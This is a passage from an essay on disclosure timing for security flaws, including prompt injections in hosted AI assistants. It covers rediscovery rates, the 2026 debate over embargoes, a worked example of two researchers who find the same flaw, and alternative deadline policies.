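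A large AI company can plan for the August conferences and has more staff than a DNS project. So many reports now arrive throughout the year that the conference peak may also matter less than it did. Still, a peak is harder to handle when the team is already behind. A researcher can avoid most of the problem by reporting in the spring, even if the talk stays in August.

### Holding back a report

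A researcher who wants a dramatic talk can delay publishing a flaw until the conference but still report it to the vendor, which can then work on a repair. Delaying the report as well is usually worse, because it leaves both the vendor and the public uninformed.

The danger is that somebody else finds the flaw in the meantime. If others rediscover it at a constant rate r, the chance that somebody has found it after time t is 1 − e^(−rt). At an illustrative rate of 0.1 a month, that is 26% after three months and 45% after six.

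Real rediscovery rates are hard to measure. The first version of *Taking Stock*, by Herr, Schneier and Morris, found that other people rediscovered 12.57% of flaws in Chrome within 60 days. If the rate were constant, that would be about 0.067 a month.

| Rate of rediscovery | After 1 month | After 3 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.067 a month (from the Chrome figure) | 6% | 18% | 33% |
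| 0.1 a month (illustrative) | 10% | 26% | 45% |
| 1 a month (illustrative) | 63% | 95% | Over 99% |

The rediscovery rate probably isn't constant. In the revised version, Herr and colleagues put rediscovery at 12.7% across their whole dataset, and for Chrome and Android more than 60% of rediscoveries came in the first month. Flaws that are easy to find, perhaps because many people are using the same new tool, get rediscovered quickly, and those that remain tend to be harder to find. If the rate does fall over time, the formula overstates the risk added by a fifth or sixth month of waiting and understates the value of reporting in the first week.

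The formula also counts every rediscovery, including those by honest researchers who report what they find. If one rediscoverer in five were an attacker, the chance of an attacker finding the flaw within six months at the illustrative rate would fall from 45% to 11%. But attackers don't announce their finds, so studies like this one miss them. Willis (2020) wrote that Project Zero regularly found flaws that real attackers had already discovered and used.

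Flashpoint criticised a study by the research organisation RAND that found rediscovery was rare. RAND used a closed dataset, so others couldn't check the result.

Once the vendor has fixed a hosted service, attackers gain little from rediscovering the flaw, so a researcher can wait for a talk without putting that product's users at much risk. The wait may still hurt makers of similar products, who could have checked for the same weakness sooner. If the vendor has decided not to fix the flaw, waiting for the talk is harder to defend, because users who knew about it could protect themselves by turning the product off.

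### The 2026 debate on embargoes

AI tools have probably raised r, and some maintainers now think that keeping flaws secret for long is pointless. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026) opened a discussion on oss-security, a public mailing list about open-source security, on 28 April 2026. Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for large projects, was tempted to assume that anyone could find a flaw a language model had found, and to stop handling such flaws under embargo.

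Bachmeyer (2026) replied that people should treat these flaws as already public, because criminals can find them with the same models that honest researchers use. Lang (2026), of the software company Red Hat, added that independent groups using language models were reporting the same issues before the embargo on the first report ended.

Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, argued on the kernel mailing list that a bug found with standard AI tools is by definition not secret. Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*, mostly agreed and had seen up to three reports of the same issue within two days. But Tarreau wanted an exception for researchers who had done unusual work to find a flaw, while conceding that most reporters wrongly believe they have done such work.

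*Security bugs*, a page in the Linux kernel documentation, now says that people who find a bug with AI help "must treat it as public". But they should not publish the reproducer, the code that triggers the bug, and should offer it to maintainers privately. For bugs that aren't yet public, the kernel team will hold back a finished fix for up to seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases.

*Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead*, an essay in Rants of a deranged squirrel, argues more broadly that embargoes have always leaked, because each vendor adds people who know the secret and one early fix can reveal the flaw to everyone else. In 2023, Phoenix Technologies mistakenly published its advisory on a flaw called LogoFAIL eight days early. At least six parties independently found one Windows flaw in 2009, long before language models. AI tools will make such independent discoveries more common, because users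 of the same tool tend to find the same things.

Its account of Dirty Frag, the Linux flaw whose five-day embargo failed in 2026, suggests that the embargo failed because an outsider noticed a repair in the kernel's public code, worked out what it fixed and published an exploit, not because someone discovered the flaw independently. That is a serious problem for open-source projects, but the maker of a hosted assistant doesn't publish its repairs.

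Others in the oss-security thread defended private coordination. Holt (2026) pointed out that attackers may never scan a small project, and that even a fix written by AI needs testing. Holt didn't expect 90 days but thought "a few would be nice". ROI AI (2026), a company that had reported about a dozen issues to the cloud software project OpenStack, doubted that duplicates were so common. It said it wouldn't have reported one serious bug if it had known that the project would make the bug public. The company had a product to sell, but if other researchers feel the same way, maintainers who refuse secrecy may receive fewer reports.

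Summing up the thread a day after opening it, Stanley wrote that private handling was causing accidental leaks, pushing overworked developers towards public AI services, and shutting out volunteers who could help. In favour of embargoes, colleagues had told Stanley that some AI providers promise not to learn from customers' prompts, that new data takes about six months to reach a model, and that searching for flaws with AI is still slow and costly. The last two points may not stay true for long. Stanley decided to keep coordinating but use embargoes only when necessary.

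An article that Bruce Schneier shared in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier on Security, 2026) draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same trend. It calls for governments, vendors and infrastructure operators to coordinate more to speed up repairs.

Several people can independently find the same flaw in a hosted service. Tom's Hardware's *Standard 90-day vulnerability disclosure policy is likely dead thanks to AI* reports that the researcher Himanshu Anand reported a flaw that let shoppers pay nothing at an online store, then learned that ten others had reported it over six weeks. At that rate, the chance of at least one rediscovery in any given week is about 81%. Anand's case is famous because it is extreme, but just as many people could find a prompt injection in a popular assistant.

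This is a strong argument for reporting AI flaws at once, but a weaker one for publishing them at once. When open-source maintainers work in public, anyone can propose a repair. Outsiders can't repair ChatGPT, so publishing a flaw immediately would warn users and show attackers how to exploit it, without giving OpenAI much extra help.

### Two researchers and one flaw

Suppose Ana and Ben each find the same prompt injection in a hosted assistant on 15 January 2026. Ana reports it that day, and Ben waits until 15 June. Both give talks about it on 6 August. To see what difference the delay makes, suppose also that each is the only person who contacts the vendor and that a repair takes 90 days.

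| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Notice period | 203 days | 52 days |
| Vendor finishes the repair | 15 April | 13 September |
| Time from discovery to repair | 90 days | 241 days |
| Time between the talk and the repair | None | 38 days |

Ben clearly did something wrong, but giving 52 days' notice wasn't wrong in itself. Anthropic will allow 45 days or less from 2027, and nobody would blame a researcher who found the flaw on 15 June and reported it that evening. Ben also didn't keep the public waiting longer than Ana did, since they spoke on the same day.

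Ben was wrong to leave the vendor unaware of the flaw for 151 days when an email would have let it start work. At the illustrative rate, there was a 39% chance that somebody else would find the flaw in that time. He waited so that he could improve his talk. If he had instead spent those months turning an unreliable attack into one the vendor could reproduce, he would deserve much less blame, even though users would have faced the same risk.

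Ben always meant to publish a working attack, and someone who is going to create a danger has a duty to warn those who can reduce it. He might answer that he owed the vendor nothing because it didn't employ him and he could have kept quiet forever, but neither fact removes that duty. He might also say that he would never have looked for the flaw without the prospect of a talk, so even a June report left users better off. That is a good defence of conferences, but it doesn't excuse his silence, because Ana got a talk without staying silent.

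Ana did take a risk that Ben avoided. By August, her flaw had been fixed for 113 days, and the vendor could have announced it first. That might have made her talk less attractive to a review board that wants new material. Conferences could remove much of Ben's temptation by giving as much credit for fixed flaws as for ones that still work.

If Ana and Ben are in the same scenario, her report gets the flaw fixed in April and his silence harms almost nobody. That is luck, because he doesn't know about her. The vendor would also have learned from a second report in January that the flaw was easy to find, and so more urgent to fix.

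### Alternatives to an event deadline

Under a policy deadline, the researcher reports the flaw immediately, publishes when the policy period ends and presents it at the next suitable conference. If the period ends after the August talks, the researcher has to present it at a later event. The policy can also set a shorter deadline for more dangerous flaws. Under its 90+30 policy, Google Project Zero cut the 90 days to seven if attackers were already using the flaw.

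This arrangement protects vendors from a short notice period, but it doesn't stop researchers from holding back a report. Under a 45-day rule, Ben's report of 15 June would fall due on 30 July, so he could comply even after keeping quiet for five months. Only a rule that counts from discovery would prohibit that delay, and outsiders usually can't tell when a researcher discovered something.

A speaker can keep the conference slot but leave the method out of the talk, which preserves some of the vendor's time to fix the flaw. In the early-announcement trial that Willis described, Project Zero similarly withholds technical details and working attack code until the deadline, according to iTnews' *Google's Project Zero to make faster vulnerability announcements*. The kernel's rule about reproducers follows the same kind of reasoning.

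It suits a flaw that is hard to find even when people know roughly where it is, which isn't true of many prompt injections. It also weakens the talk, so a speaker is more likely to agree to it as a compromise than to plan it from the start.

A neutral coordinator such as CERT/CC can judge a request for more time more fairly than the researcher or the vendor, because it has no talk to give or product to defend. It can also set a default deadline when they disagree. From 2002 to 2011, CERT/CC gave vendors 45 days before disclosing a flaw. In 2010 the security company Rapid7 built its own policy around this, giving the vendor 15 days before telling CERT/CC, for a total of 60. A researcher with an August talk could do the same by reporting the flaw to the vendor by early June.

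A coordinator needs time to read the report and find the right people, so involving one may add little when the report concerns a single AI company that answers its email. A coordinator is more useful when the company does not reply.

Disclosure windows could arguably be shorter for hosted services, because the vendor doesn't have to ship updates to users. The browser figures suggest this could remove 37 days of release time from a 90-day window. The remaining 53 days would still be far more than the browser teams took to write their patches.

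That reasoning works for an access-control bug in a chatbot's website. For prompt injections, most vendors in the 2025 and 2026 cases took longer than 53 days to make repairs, so a shorter window would probably have the same result as ZDI's. Many flaws would be repaired faster, but more would be announced without a repair. A better rule might give the vendor 30 days to put a stopgap in place, such as a confirmation step or a disabled feature, and have the researcher wait 90 days before publishing the method. If the vendor did nothing in the first 30 days, the researcher could warn users then, without waiting for August.
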